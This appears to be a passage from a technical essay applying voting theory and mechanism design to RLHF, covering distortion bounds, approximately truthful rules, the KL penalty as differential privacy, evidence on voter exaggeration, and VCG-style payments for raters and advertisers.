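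Random dictatorship guarantees a ratio of 3 in any space, including one with many features. Let $t_i$ be voter $i$'s favourite and $a^*$ the alternative with the smallest total distance. The distance from voter $j$ to $t_i$ can't exceed the length of a detour through $a^*$ and voter $i$:

$$D(j,t_i) \;\le\; D(j,a^*) + D(a^*,i) + D(i,t_i) \;\le\; D(j,a^*) + 2D(i,a^*).$$

The second step holds because voter $i$ is at least as close to $t_i$ as to $a^*$. Averaging over all pairs of voters gives three times the smallest average distance.

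The guarantee of 3 is consistent with the earlier result that random dictatorship can have a distortion of $d-1$ with $d$ features, because the guarantee compares average distances and the earlier result compares average utilities. Ge and colleagues point out that in their model, 1 minus a rater's utility behaves like a distance, so the guarantee applies there as well. In their bad example with 101 features, the shared second choice is worth 0.5 to each rater, while random dictatorship yields an average of only 0.005. That is a loss of a factor of 100 in utility, but the corresponding distances are 0.5 and 0.995, which differ by a factor of just under 2.

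A developer who cares about utility can still use the distance bound when some response suits nearly everyone. If the best response has an average utility of 0.95, its average distance is 0.05. Random dictatorship at most triples that distance, so its average utility is at least 0.85. If the best response has an average utility of 0.7, the bound guarantees only 0.1, and at two-thirds or below it guarantees nothing.

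## Approximate honesty, many raters and many prompts

Under a truthful rule, nobody can gain anything by lying. Bhaskar and Ghosh also study a relaxed standard, δ-truthfulness, under which lying can gain a person at most $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1. For any such $\delta$, they construct a rule with distortion close to 1, whereas the distortion of a truthful rule must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt m$.

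The proof of the $\sqrt m$ bound fails if the rule may let a voter gain an amount as small as about $1/n$ by lying. The proof used ten blocks of ten alternatives, with one voter per block who values each alternative in it at 0.1. Suppose there are 1,000 voters instead, 100 per block, and one of them comes to value a single alternative in the block, $a$, at 1 and the rest at 0. A truthful rule can't respond by raising the block's total probability, because a voter with the old utilities would then gain by submitting the new ballot. If the rule may let a voter gain up to 0.001 by lying, it may raise the block's probability by 0.01, because a voter with the old utilities gains only 0.1 times the rise. If all 100 voters in the block change their minds in the same way, its probability may rise by 1, and nothing in the proof stops the rule from electing $a$.

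Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, find the same threshold for rules that use rankings, with a fixed number of alternatives and a growing electorate. If the permitted gain shrinks faster than $1/n$, the only rules left are the mixtures of one-voter and two-alternative rules in Gibbard's 1977 theorem. If it shrinks more slowly, every deterministic rule has an approximately truthful version. This version is based on the number of ballots that would have to change for each alternative to win. An alternative's chance of winning falls linearly with this number and reaches zero for alternatives too far behind, so one ballot barely changes it. With 100 million voters, three alternatives and a permitted gain of 0.001, the winner is always an alternative that could have won under the original rule with at most 12,500 ballots changed.

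### What the drift penalty does to incentives

RLHF already has a similar safeguard, although developers add it for other reasons. McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* connects honesty with differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data. An algorithm meets this standard if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. People who can barely change the outcome gain little by lying, whatever their utilities are. McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism meets the standard by choosing each outcome with a probability proportional to an exponential function of its score.

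A policy trained with the KL penalty has almost the same form:

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that the extra factor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does not weaken the privacy guarantee. They study privacy, not strategic raters, but their result and McSherry and Talwar's observation together imply a limit on what a rater can gain by lying.

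Suppose $r$ is the average of $n$ raters' scores, all between 0 and 1. One rater can change $r(y)$ by at most $1/n$, which changes $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ by a factor of at most $e^{1/(n\lambda)}$. The total that rescales the probabilities changes by at most the same factor. So $\pi(y)$ changes by a factor of at most $e^{2/(n\lambda)}$, and since no utility exceeds 1, a lie gains at most

$$e^{2/(n\lambda)} - 1.$$

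This holds for any utilities between 0 and 1, even if they have nothing to do with the scores. If a rater's honest scores are their utilities, we can get a much smaller bound. Let the rater move gradually from honest scores $u$ to false scores $s$. At every point on the way, their expected utility changes at the rate

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,s) - \mathrm{Var}(u)}{n\lambda},$$

where the covariance and variance are over the responses of the policy at that point. Let $D$ be the average distance of $u$ from its mean. The covariance is at most $D/2$, because $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and the variance is at least $D^2$. The difference $D/2 - D^2$ is never more than $1/16$, so the whole lie gains at most $1/(16n\lambda)$.

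A short argument also limits the loss of welfare when raters are honest. Training maximises the average reward minus the drift penalty. A policy that always gave the best response, $y^*$, would have a reward of $r(y^*)$ and a penalty of $\lambda\ln(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*))$. The trained policy does at least as well on reward minus penalty, and its own penalty can't be negative. Its average welfare therefore falls short of the optimum by at most

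$$\lambda \ln\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*)}.$$

The table applies these formulas to 10,000 raters and 1,000 responses that are equally likely under the starting model.

| $\lambda$ | Largest gain from lying, any utilities | Largest gain if honest scores are utilities | Largest shortfall in average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00006 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

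A smaller $\lambda$ gives raters more to gain by lying but brings the policy closer to the optimum. With more raters, a developer can reduce both the gain from lying and the policy's distance from the optimum.

The example of the popular alternative in eleventh place shows how much this helps. It has 1,001 alternatives and 1,100 voters, and every truthful rule that uses only rankings has a distortion of at least 34. With $\lambda$ at 0.01 and equal starting probabilities, a policy trained on honest scores gives the popular response 88% of the time. Its distortion is 1.13, and no rater can gain more than 0.006 by lying.

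### Where these guarantees weaken

The shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses, but real responses can be extremely unlikely. Suppose a response has 200 words and the starting model assigns each word a 50% chance given the words before it. The natural logarithm of one over the response's probability is about 139, so with $\lambda$ at 0.01 the bound is 1.39. This bound is useless because average welfare can't exceed 1.

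It becomes useful again if many texts are nearly as good as the best one. Suppose all the responses within 0.05 of the optimum have a combined starting probability of one in a thousand. Comparing the trained policy with one that gives only these responses, in their original proportions, shows that the shortfall is at most 0.05 plus 0.07, or 0.12. But if the starting model almost never produces anything that raters like, no such group exists, and a developer who wants responses that raters like has to accept a smaller $\lambda$ or improve the starting model first.

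A shortfall of 0.07 also matters more when the best response has a low average welfare. If that welfare is 0.9, the distortion is at most 1.08. If it is 0.1, the bound is about 3.2, and below 0.07 there is no guarantee. The best response has a low average welfare when every rater wants something different, as in many of the worst cases for truthful rules.

With five raters per prompt, as for some of Nvidia's data, and $\lambda$ at 0.01, the sharper bound on a rater's gain is 1.25, so it rules out nothing. But a reward model that learns from many prompts pools more people's answers. For comparisons, Zhang and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in $d$ features and that the comparisons cover all the features well. Changing one answer among $N$ then changes the log-probability of a response by at most order $d/(N\lambda)$. If each of $n$ raters gives $s$ answers, $N$ is $ns$, but a rater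 can falsify all $s$, so the limit per rater is of order $d/(n\lambda)$. Collecting more answers from the same people doesn't improve that limit. Under Kleine Buening and colleagues' median method, by contrast, a rater's possible gain shrinks as that rater answers more questions.

The constants are large too. With ten features, well-spread comparisons, weights of length at most 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.01, a limit of about 0.02 per rater requires close to a million raters. Zhang and colleagues' privacy guarantee covers only one response sampled from the policy, since an observer can learn more from many. That is enough for honesty, because a rater's expected utility is an average over single responses and doesn't depend on how many the model gives.

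### If raters take small gains

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) object in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that the exponential mechanism makes every report nearly optimal, so honesty has no particular advantage. They give a pricing example in which a lie is the best strategy whatever the others do.

To see the danger, we can give the ten-rater example 10,000 raters in the same proportions and set $\lambda$ to 0.01. One of the 6,000 raters who prefer A, the plain answer, gains almost nothing by scoring B, the answer with a warning, at 0, but loses nothing either. About 3,800 such lies are enough to put A ahead, and if all 6,000 raters lie, average welfare falls from 0.94 to 0.6. The welfare guarantee covers only honest scores, and we can't infer much about what thousands of raters will do from the bound on what one rater can gain.

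Birrell and Pass argue that people often don't bother with a lie that gains them little. Lying may make them uneasy, finding a lie that works takes effort, and someone unsure of the other ballots may not think the gain is worth the risk. This is plausible for paid raters working through a long queue of prompts. It is less plausible for people who already know a lie that works, and giving the rival response the lowest score is an easy one to learn.

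Bhaskar and Ghosh find that when voters act on their incentives under range voting, the welfare loss in equilibrium is unbounded in general. In an equilibrium, no voter can gain by changing only their own ballot. Suppose all ten raters score C, the refusal, at 1 and everything else at 0. C wins by 10 to 0, and no rater can change that alone. Welfare is 0.4 instead of 9.4, and if the four raters who slightly like C valued it at 0, the ratio between the two welfare totals would be infinite.

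But the raters seem unlikely to end up there. Bhaskar and Ghosh prove that equilibria reached through natural dynamics, in which voters adjust their ballots over time, have a distortion close to 1. If the ten raters start with honest ballots, B leads by 3.4, and none of the six who prefer A can reduce that lead by more than 0.9. None of them can change the winner alone, so the honest ballots are already an equilibrium.

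Bhaskar and Ghosh's reassuring result doesn't apply to training, where the policy responds a little to every score. With ten raters and $\lambda$ at 0.1, each of the six does slightly better by scoring B at 0, however many of the others do the same. If all six do this, expected welfare falls from 9.3 to about 6.4.

Raters may also act together, and one person with many accounts has the same influence as a group of that size. McSherry and Talwar note that differentially private rules resist coalitions, but the resistance weakens as the coalition grows. For a group of $t$ raters, the argument behind the sharper bound limits the average gain per member to $t/(16n\lambda)$. With 10,000 raters and $\lambda$ at 0.01, members of a group of 100 can gain at most about 0.06 each on average. For a group of 1,600, the bound reaches 1 and no longer restricts the gain.

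### Making honesty strictly better

Nissim and colleagues make honesty strictly best by occasionally replacing the exponential mechanism with another procedure. In one of their examples, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes, and each candidate will attend whichever of the two they prefer. The government usually chooses the two with the exponential mechanism, but occasionally it picks them at random and sends each candidate to the one ranked higher in that candidate's report. A candidate who lied about their second and third choices may then be sent to the one they like less, and this risk outweighs the tiny gain from lying. As the population size $n$ grows, the government can make the random draw rarer, and the shortfall in average welfare shrinks on the order of $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$.

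The repair works because the penalty for lying does not depend on how many other people there are. It requires an outcome specific to each person that the government can impose. A chatbot that behaves the same way towards everyone provides no such outcome. A developer could perhaps create one by sometimes giving a rater, as a user, responses chosen using that rater's own scores, but only if the rater couldn't ask again.

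Running the quadratic lottery for a randomly drawn rater is not a good substitute, even though honesty is strictly best under it. Each rater is drawn with probability $1/n$, so the penalty for lying shrinks as fast as the gain, and adding raters doesn't make the penalty outweigh the gain.

### Raters who don't know what the others want

Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, requires only that honesty be best on average for a voter who expects the others to be honest. Each voter knows how likely the others are to have various utilities, but not their actual utilities. Kim also assumes that voters' utilities are independent and that, before the vote, no alternative is more likely to be popular than another.

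Under these assumptions, Kim shows that for every ordinal rule that is efficient in expectation, there is an ordinal rule that makes honesty optimal and gives everyone the same expected utility as the original rule. With three alternatives, the Borda count is efficient in this sense if second choices are worth 0.5 on average. Raters would then have no reason to lie if their comparisons were pooled into a Borda ranking, as long as they had no information about which responses were popular.

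Kim proves that with three or more alternatives and voters who are alike in advance, some cardinal (score-based) rule makes honesty optimal and has higher expected welfare than any ordinal rule. With three alternatives, each voter gives 1 to their favourite, 0 to their last choice, and one of two permitted scores to their second choice.

Suppose the electorate is large, the permitted scores are 1/4 and 3/4, and second choices are equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. Take a voter whose second choice is worth $a$. Giving it the higher score gains them $a$ if it is tied with their last choice, and loses them $1-a$ if it is tied with their favourite. Since no alternative is more likely to be popular than another, the two ties are equally likely, and the higher score pays exactly when

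$$a - (1-a) > 0,$$

which means when $a$ is above 1/2. The voters who choose 3/4 have second choices worth 3/4 on average, and those who choose 1/4 have second choices worth 1/4 on average. The ballots are therefore right on average within each group, while a rule that saw only rankings would have to treat every second choice as worth 1/2.

The symmetry between the two ties is essential. In the household medicines example, raters can guess that hardly anybody wants the refusal. A tie between A and B is then far more likely than one between B and C, so the six raters should give B the lower score even though it is worth 0.9 to them. Kim cites an earlier result by Majumdar and Sen that, in a setting without this symmetry where voters can have any ranking, dictatorships are the only ordinal rules that make honesty optimal. Raters who judge two anonymous samples from the same model may come close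 to meeting Kim's assumptions, but raters who know which kinds of answer are controversial do not.

With only two alternatives, a voter's strength of feeling can't change their average influence, for the same reason that truthful rules are ordinal in that case. If voters are alike in advance, a majority rule, possibly with a threshold other than half, is therefore the best a designer can do. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, find that when voters differ in advance but the rule has to treat their ballots alike, scores can sometimes help if there are three or more voters, but not if there are only two.

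In their example, three people decide whether to adopt a reform. Two have high stakes and value it at either 10 or −100, and the third values it at 1 or −1, with equal probability in each case. The best anonymous ordinal rule adopts the reform only if all three favour it, because if one person is opposed, there is a two in three chance that this person values it at −100. The rule's expected welfare is 2.625. A cardinal rule can also adopt the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, which raises expected welfare to 5.

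Azrieli and colleagues keep people truthful under this rule by also specifying what happens after reports that nobody should submit. If a high-stakes person reports 1 instead of 10, the reform becomes less likely in some cases and more likely in others, and its overall probability stays at one half. For the third person, the probability is one quarter whatever they report. The rule uses the scores to identify which people have high stakes in general, and gives those people more influence. A developer who already knows that some raters have more at stake, for example because a prompt concerns their illness, could give them more weight directly. Azrieli and colleagues also point out that such rules are sensitive to how likely each utility is, and that everyone has to know these probabilities. Few developers know them for their raters.

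### A budget across many prompts

Raters usually judge many prompts, while the voting theorems are about a single decision. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, use repetition to limit exaggeration. Each person reports on many independent copies of the same decision and must report each preference as often as it occurs. A person who has strong preferences one time in five can report a strong preference only that often. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the utility lost to incentive problems becomes negligible as the number of copies grows.

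Suppose a rater judges 100 prompts with three responses each. The middle response is worth 0.9 to the rater on 50 prompts and 0.1 on the other 50, and the developer knows these proportions. Let $R$ be the rater's expected utility when the model gives something other than the middle response. If $R$ is 0.996, as it was for the six raters, the rater would like to score every middle response at 0. The budget requires a score of 0.9 on exactly 50 prompts and 0.1 on the rest, so the rater can only choose which prompts get 0.9.

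Say a high score makes the model more likely to give the middle response by some small probability $k$, compared with a low score. If the rater moves a high score from a prompt where the response is worth 0.9 to one where it is worth 0.1, expected utility changes by

$$-k(0.9 - R) + k(0.1 - R) = -0.8k.$$

$R$ cancels out. The rater would still prefer every middle response to have a lower score, but because the total is fixed, this preference doesn't affect which responses should get the high scores. The rater does best by assigning those scores truthfully.

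The cancellation requires $k$ to be the same for both prompts. If a score had more than about nine times as much influence on the first prompt as on the second, perhaps because opinion on the first prompt was evenly divided, the rater would do better to lie on both. Jackson and Sonnenschein avoid this by assuming that the decisions are independent copies of one another. Real prompts vary in how contested they are, and scores on one prompt also affect the responses to others.

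A budget also forces some raters to lie. If the middle response were worth 0.9 to a rater on 70 of the 100 prompts, the rater would have to understate its value on 20 of them. With many independent prompts, such deviations become small relative to the total, provided the developer has the right frequencies for that rater. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) had to loosen the original paper's bound on the number of lies, but the fraction of lies still goes to zero as the number of decisions grows.

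This approach works even when people act on small gains, which approximate truthfulness assumes they ignore. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the utilities in every equilibrium of their method approach the intended ones, and that coalitions can't manipulate it. It doesn't require payments or comparing one person's utility with another's. But it works on average for known frequencies of preferences, and it doesn't bound distortion, which measures the worst case over all sets of utilities.

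Linking decisions can also reveal which ones matter to a person. The unit-range scale hides this when each prompt is scored separately, but a rater with a budget across prompts could save strong scores for the prompts that matter most to them. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) develop a proof of concept for elections in which voters' stakes are completely unknown. Their method links several elections so that voters' behaviour reveals their stakes, which keeps the distortion bounded in each election.

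## Which raters want to sway the model, and what payment changes

The voting bounds assume that raters care how the finished model behaves and that nobody can pay them to be honest. Whether either assumption holds depends on who the raters are. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and the platform's contracts influence who they are.

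### What different raters have to gain

Contractors score responses for pay, often on prompts they would never have written. The developer gives them a rubric, so they score how well a response follows it, and their own preferences hardly affect the score. A contractor who misreports mainly saves time or avoids trouble with a reviewer. If pay or future work depends on agreeing with other raters, a contractor also gains by reporting what they expect the others to say. The voting bounds have little bearing on contractors, because contractors barely care which response wins and the developer isn't trying to maximise their welfare.

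Volunteers in a project that gathers public input on a model's behaviour are much more like voters. They usually take part because they care about the result. The questions tend to be contested, and there may be only a few hundred participants. An open project also has to explain how it combines their answers, and participants can use that explanation to work out how to exaggerate.

It is less clear whether users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button want to sway the model. They care how the model treats them, but one click among millions changes almost nothing, and most people probably click without thinking about training. A two-way button also has no middle score to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that raters who always choose the response they report preferring can misstate which response they prefer, but not how strongly, and with two responses per prompt they have no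 reason to misstate it. A determined user can still click many times or open more accounts.

Organised groups have the most to gain from swaying the model. Sun and colleagues consider the departments of a company, or hospitals in one city, that share a single fine-tuned model. There are few of them, and each submits an entire reward function and has to use the resulting model. Advertisers who want a chatbot to mention their products are in the same position, and so is a campaign that can tell its members how to score.

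### Do people exaggerate when they can?

The best evidence comes from a laboratory experiment in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021). In groups of five, 120 people each proposed how to divide 100 units of money among three public projects. Each participant was assigned an ideal division and earned more the closer the group's decision came to it. Half the groups used the average of the five proposals, and the other half used the median for each project, scaled so that the three amounts added up to 100.

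Averaging rewards exaggeration here for the same reason as in a reward model. In one of the set-ups, the five honest proposals average (23, 22.6, 54.4), and one participant's ideal is (70, 10, 20). If this participant proposes (100, 0, 0), the average moves to (29, 20.6, 50.4), and the total gap between the decision and their ideal shrinks from 94 to 82. This earns them only about one extra euro cent, but the payoff rises steeply for anyone who can bring the average close to their ideal.

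Each rule produced 288 group decisions. None of the decisions under averaging matched what honest proposals would have produced, compared with 39 under the median rule. A mismatch doesn't prove exaggeration, since one participant's mistake is enough to cause it. But Puppe and Rollmann also found that people largely voted for extremes under averaging, at least where the best extreme was easy to identify. They describe this as consistent with earlier experiments in which people voted on a single number, including Marchese and Montefiori's *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (2011).

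In the median groups, too, many participants misreported when their proposals could not affect the median, though this did not lower their payoffs. In two of the four set-ups, the rescaling meant that one participant could have gotten exactly their ideal division by lying, but nobody discovered how. Welfare was still significantly higher under the median than under averaging. The median groups reached the division with the highest total payoff in 38 of their 288 decisions, and the averaging groups never did.

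Surveys of voters suggest much less strategy. Igersheim, Durand and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Voting Methods*, analysed a survey from the last days of the 2016 US presidential campaign. Its 2,347 respondents scored candidates from 0 to 5 in a range vote, and separately gave their honest assessments on the same scale. In a large election, a fully strategic range voter would use only 0 and 5. The respondents used the whole scale, and the two sets of scores had very similar distributions. Range votes were slightly higher on average, at 1.77 against 1.58 with four candidates and 1.78 against 1.41 with nine.

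Igersheim and colleagues conclude that people gave little or no thought to strategy when voting. However, the range votes elected nobody, so respondents had nothing to gain from exaggerating. Individual changes could also have cancelled out, leaving the overall distributions similar.

*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment at French polling stations that came closer to a real election. During the first round of the 2012 presidential election, the researchers invited 4,319 voters to cast experimental ballots, and 2,340 agreed. They asked people to treat these as real votes and deliberately didn't ask for a separate honest opinion. In Strasbourg, voters graded ten candidates from 0 to 20. About 42% of the grades were 0, which included blanks, and 3% were 20. More than half were therefore in between, whereas a strategic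 voter in a large election would give only 0s and 20s.

These voters had no stake in the experimental result, but a financial stake may not be enough to make people fully strategic. Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2016), in *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting*, compared the French ballots with a laboratory version that paid people according to who won. In both, they found behaviour that contradicts strict rationality. They attribute it at the polling stations to voters' wish to express themselves, but had no explanation for it in the laboratory.

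Together, the experiments suggest that people exaggerate when they have something to gain and can easily see how, and that score forms alone don't make them exaggerate.

### Exaggeration, scale use and carelessness

How extreme a score is doesn't prove whether the rater was strategic or honest, because scores also depend on the scale. In the French experiment, voters in Saint-Etienne used the grades 0, 1 and 2, and voters in Louvigny used −1, 0 and 1. These scales differ only by a constant, so a range-voting theorist would treat them as identical. With 1 added to the Louvigny grades and both groups weighted to match the national result, the average grade was 0.82 in Louvigny and 0.56 in Saint-Etienne.

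Part of the gap arose because blanks counted as 0, which was the middle grade in Louvigny but the lowest in Saint-Etienne. But blanks can't explain why the Green candidate, Eva Joly, got the top grade from 20% of voters on the scale with a negative grade and from 8% on the other. Marine Le Pen, whom many voters firmly rejected, finished fifth on one scale and eighth on the other. A developer who relabels a rating form could therefore change which responses a reward model favours, even if every rater is honest.

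Carelessness shows up differently, as inconsistent answers. All the French participants also cast an approval ballot, marking each candidate yes or no. Some gave a candidate they had rejected a higher grade than one they had approved. This happened on less than 4% of ballots with three grades and on 8.9% with 21 grades. Baujard and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of using such a fine scale.

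In the household medicines example, six raters prefer A, the plain answer, to B, the answer with a warning. The table shows how one of them might fill in a form.

| Rater | A | B | C | B after rescaling to the unit range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Honest but avoids the ends of the scale | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Exaggerates | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores at random | any | any | any | uninformative |

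Rescaling corrects the cautious rater's scores, and averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of the random ones. But the exaggerator's ballot is identical to that of an honest rater who finds B worthless, so the exaggeration can't be detected from a single ballot.

An experiment could help distinguish exaggeration from raters' habits in using the scale. A developer could tell a random half of the raters that their scores will train a model they will use, and tell the other half that the scores are only for research. Scale habits should be the same in both halves, but exaggeration should appear mainly in the first half, and mostly on responses that are close rivals of a rater's favourite. Raters might also take more care when their scores matter, but care should make their repeated answers more consistent without pushing rivals to the bottom of the scale. Nobody seems to have published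 such a study of paid raters, so how often they exaggerate remains unknown.

### Charging people for their influence

Money changes what a truthful rule can do. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the standard method between 1961 and 1973. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule picks the alternative with the highest total score, as range voting does, and then charges each person for the loss that their participation causes the others. If $y^*$ is the winner and $\hat u_j$ are the reported utilities, person $i$ pays

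$$\max_y \sum_{j \ne i} \hat u_j(y) \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} \hat u_j(y^*).$$

If the ten raters are honest, B wins by 9.4 to 6. Removing any one rater would still leave B the winner, so nobody pays anything.

Honesty has to be each rater's best strategy whatever the others do, so suppose three of the six raters who prefer A have already lowered B to 0. B then leads by only 6.7 to 6, and a fourth rater can make A win by doing the same. We measure utility in money, so a charge of 0.8 cancels a benefit of 0.8.

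| | Fourth rater scores B at 0.9 | Fourth rater scores B at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for A and B | 6 and 6.7 | 6 and 5.8 |
| Winner | B | A |
| Rater's utility from the winner | 0.9 | 1 |
| Other nine raters' best total | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Other nine raters' total for the winner | 5.8 | 5 |
| Charge | 0 | 0.8 |
| Utility after the charge | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Without charges, the lie gains the rater 0.1. With them, it loses 0.7.

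This works in general because of what the charge does to a rater's goals. After paying, rater $i$ is left with

$$u_i(y^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat u_j(y^*) - \max_y \sum_{j \ne i} \hat u_j(y).$$

The last term doesn't depend on rater $i$'s report, so the rater wants the rule to maximise the sum of their own true utility and everybody else's reported utility. The rule maximises that sum exactly if the rater reports $u_i$.

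When raters report honestly, the alternative with the highest total utility wins, so the distortion is 1 for any number of raters and responses. None of the lower bounds for truthful rules applies, because their proofs all assume that a person's utility depends only on which alternative wins.

### Charges for a trained model

Sun and colleagues extend VCG to training, which produces a policy instead of a single winner. Each group pays the amount by which its presence lowers the rest of the training objective, which is the other groups' total utility minus the drift penalty.

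We apply this to the ten raters, again with equal starting probabilities and $\lambda = 0.1$. The table shows what happens when only one of the six exaggerates.

| | Honest | Scores B at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility from the policy | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Charge | 0.0002 | 0.027 |
| Utility after the charge | 0.903 | 0.881 |

The charge for the lie is about six times what the rater gains from it. Even an honest rater pays a tiny amount, because every report moves the policy a little.

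Sun and colleagues prove that their charges also remove the incentive for a group to overstate its size. Under certain conditions, any other charges that work differ from theirs essentially only by amounts that don't depend on the group's own report. Honesty remains approximately optimal if the developer measures the groups' preferences with some error. In their experiments with language models, the charges made exaggeration unprofitable.

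The argument that VCG makes raters honest requires the developer's algorithm to find the exact optimum. If it finds only a fairly good policy, a false report might steer it to one that the rater likes better. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) point out in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* that finding the exact optimum over all possible texts is intractable.

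Their alternative, MOSAIC, is an auction for advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's reply. If a user asks how to learn an instrument online, a music school and an instrument shop may each want a mention. MOSAIC generates a limited number of candidate replies, and each advertiser, or its own model, reports how much each candidate is worth to it. MOSAIC then draws one reply at random. A reply's probability of being drawn rises exponentially with its total value to the advertisers and also depends on how likely an ordinary model would be to write it.

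The charges rely on the same fact about convex functions as Feige and Tennenholtz's lotteries. Let $s_y$ be the weight that candidate $y$ has before anyone reports, $R(y)$ the advertisers' total reported value for it, and $\tau$ the weight on staying close to the ordinary model. MOSAIC's probabilities are the slopes of the convex function

$$\tau \ln \sum_y s_y\, e^{R(y)/\tau}.$$

Honest reporting is optimal for each advertiser if the charge leaves them with this amount, apart from a term that doesn't depend on their own report. The developer can calculate the sum exactly because it covers only the candidates. Honesty is therefore optimal even with a few candidates, and the replies approach the ideal distribution as the number of candidates grows.

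MOSAIC sets the remaining term so that an advertiser's net benefit is proportional to what they add to total welfare. An advertiser can still lose money on a particular reply, because the reply drawn may not mention them. In Soumalias and colleagues' experiments, advertisers had a net gain on average.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies how a designer can learn people's values when they compare outcomes instead of rating them numerically. It builds on earlier work in which people gave numerical feedback on a finite set of allocations, and VCG charges made honesty optimal in the limit as the designer's estimates improved.

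### Who pays, and who counts

These methods suit businesses that expect to pay. In Sun and colleagues' setting, groups split the cost of training, so the charges only make their shares uneven. Ordinary raters, by contrast, expect to be paid. Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical in real-world applications".

A developer could pay every rater a fixed fee and subtract the charge from it. Under plain VCG, a charge never exceeds the rater's own reported gain, because otherwise a different response would have had the highest total. A fee equal to the value of moving from a rater's worst response to their best therefore covers any charge. If that value is $1, ten raters cost at most $10 per prompt. Ten campaigners who would each give $100 to get their way would need $1,000 in fees per prompt, or $33 million for 33,000 prompts, about as many as OpenAI used to fit InstructGPT's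 reward model. The developer would recover almost none of it, since most charges are zero. Refunds that depend on a rater's own report can't solve the problem either, because they would bring back the incentive to lie.

Measuring utility in money also gives wealthy people more influence. Suppose one of the six raters who prefer A feels exactly as the other five do but is rich, and would pay $40 for A and $36 for B where they would pay $1 and $0.90. The four who prefer B would each pay $1 for it. The totals are then $45 for A and $44.50 for B, so A wins even though everyone is honest. The rich rater pays $3.50 for an improvement worth $4 to them. On the unit-range scale, which counts everybody's feelings equally, welfare is 6 under A, compared with 9.4 under B. VCG maximises total willingness to pay instead. With MOSAIC, the users who read the replies don't bid, and only the pull towards the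 ordinary model protects them.

A developer could try to avoid this by treating one unit on each rater's rescaled scale as worth a dollar, but then the charges would no longer match how much the outcome is worth to each rater. For example, a charge of 80 cents would not deter someone willing to pay $4 to replace B with A.

Raters can also avoid the payment by colluding. In the ten-rater example, a single exaggerator pays 0.8 for tipping the result. If five of the six agree to score B at 0, A wins by 6 to 4.9. A would still win by 5 to 4.9 if we removed any one of the five, so none of them changed the result alone and none of them pays. Welfare falls by 3.4, and the developer collects nothing.

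One person can do the same with false accounts. If all ten raters are honest and one of them registers five extra accounts that score A at 1 and B at 0, A wins 11 to 9.4. A would still win if any one account were removed, so VCG again charges nobody. VCG therefore protects a developer who can verify a fixed set of participants, but it would be a poor defence for a feedback button that anyone can press from a new account.

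### Rewarding accuracy with influence

A developer who can't charge raters can give more weight to those who prove accurate. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, design such a system for training that proceeds in rounds. Each rater reports a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the probability that one response is better than another. The developer averages the reports using the raters' current weights, trains the model and releases it, and then observes which response customers preferred, recorded as $p = 1$ or $p = 0$. Each rater's weight changes according to

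$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\,\big(1 - \alpha \cdot \overline{(x-p)^2}\big),$$

where the bar denotes an average over the prompts in that round and $\alpha$ sets how fast weights fall.

A rater who believes that customers will prefer the first response with probability $q$ expects a squared error of

$$(x-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first part depends on the report, and it is smallest at $x = q$. With $q = 0.7$, an honest report has an expected error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 1 raises it to 0.30. Raters who want as much weight as possible therefore report what they believe.

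Hao and Duan compare the system with the most accurate single rater in hindsight. Over $T$ rounds, the total extra error is of order $\sqrt T$, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. Weighting raters equally leaves a constant error per round. In their model, taking the median does too, because raters who want influence try to guess where the median will be, and any number they all settle on is an equilibrium. Their simulations show the same pattern, but use randomly generated preferences instead of human raters. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* also aims for an average error that shrinks towards zero.

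The system depends on an unusual assumption, which is that raters want weight for its own sake. Raters who want a particular policy still have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose that a rater loses $k$ dollars' worth of future influence or pay for each unit of squared error, and that each unit added to the report is worth $b$ dollars to them through its effect on the model. Exaggerating by $\varepsilon$ then gains

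$$b\,\varepsilon - k\,\varepsilon^2,$$

which is largest at $\varepsilon = b/2k$. The cost of a small exaggeration is tiny because it depends on the square of $\varepsilon$, so any rater with a stake in the result exaggerates at least a little.

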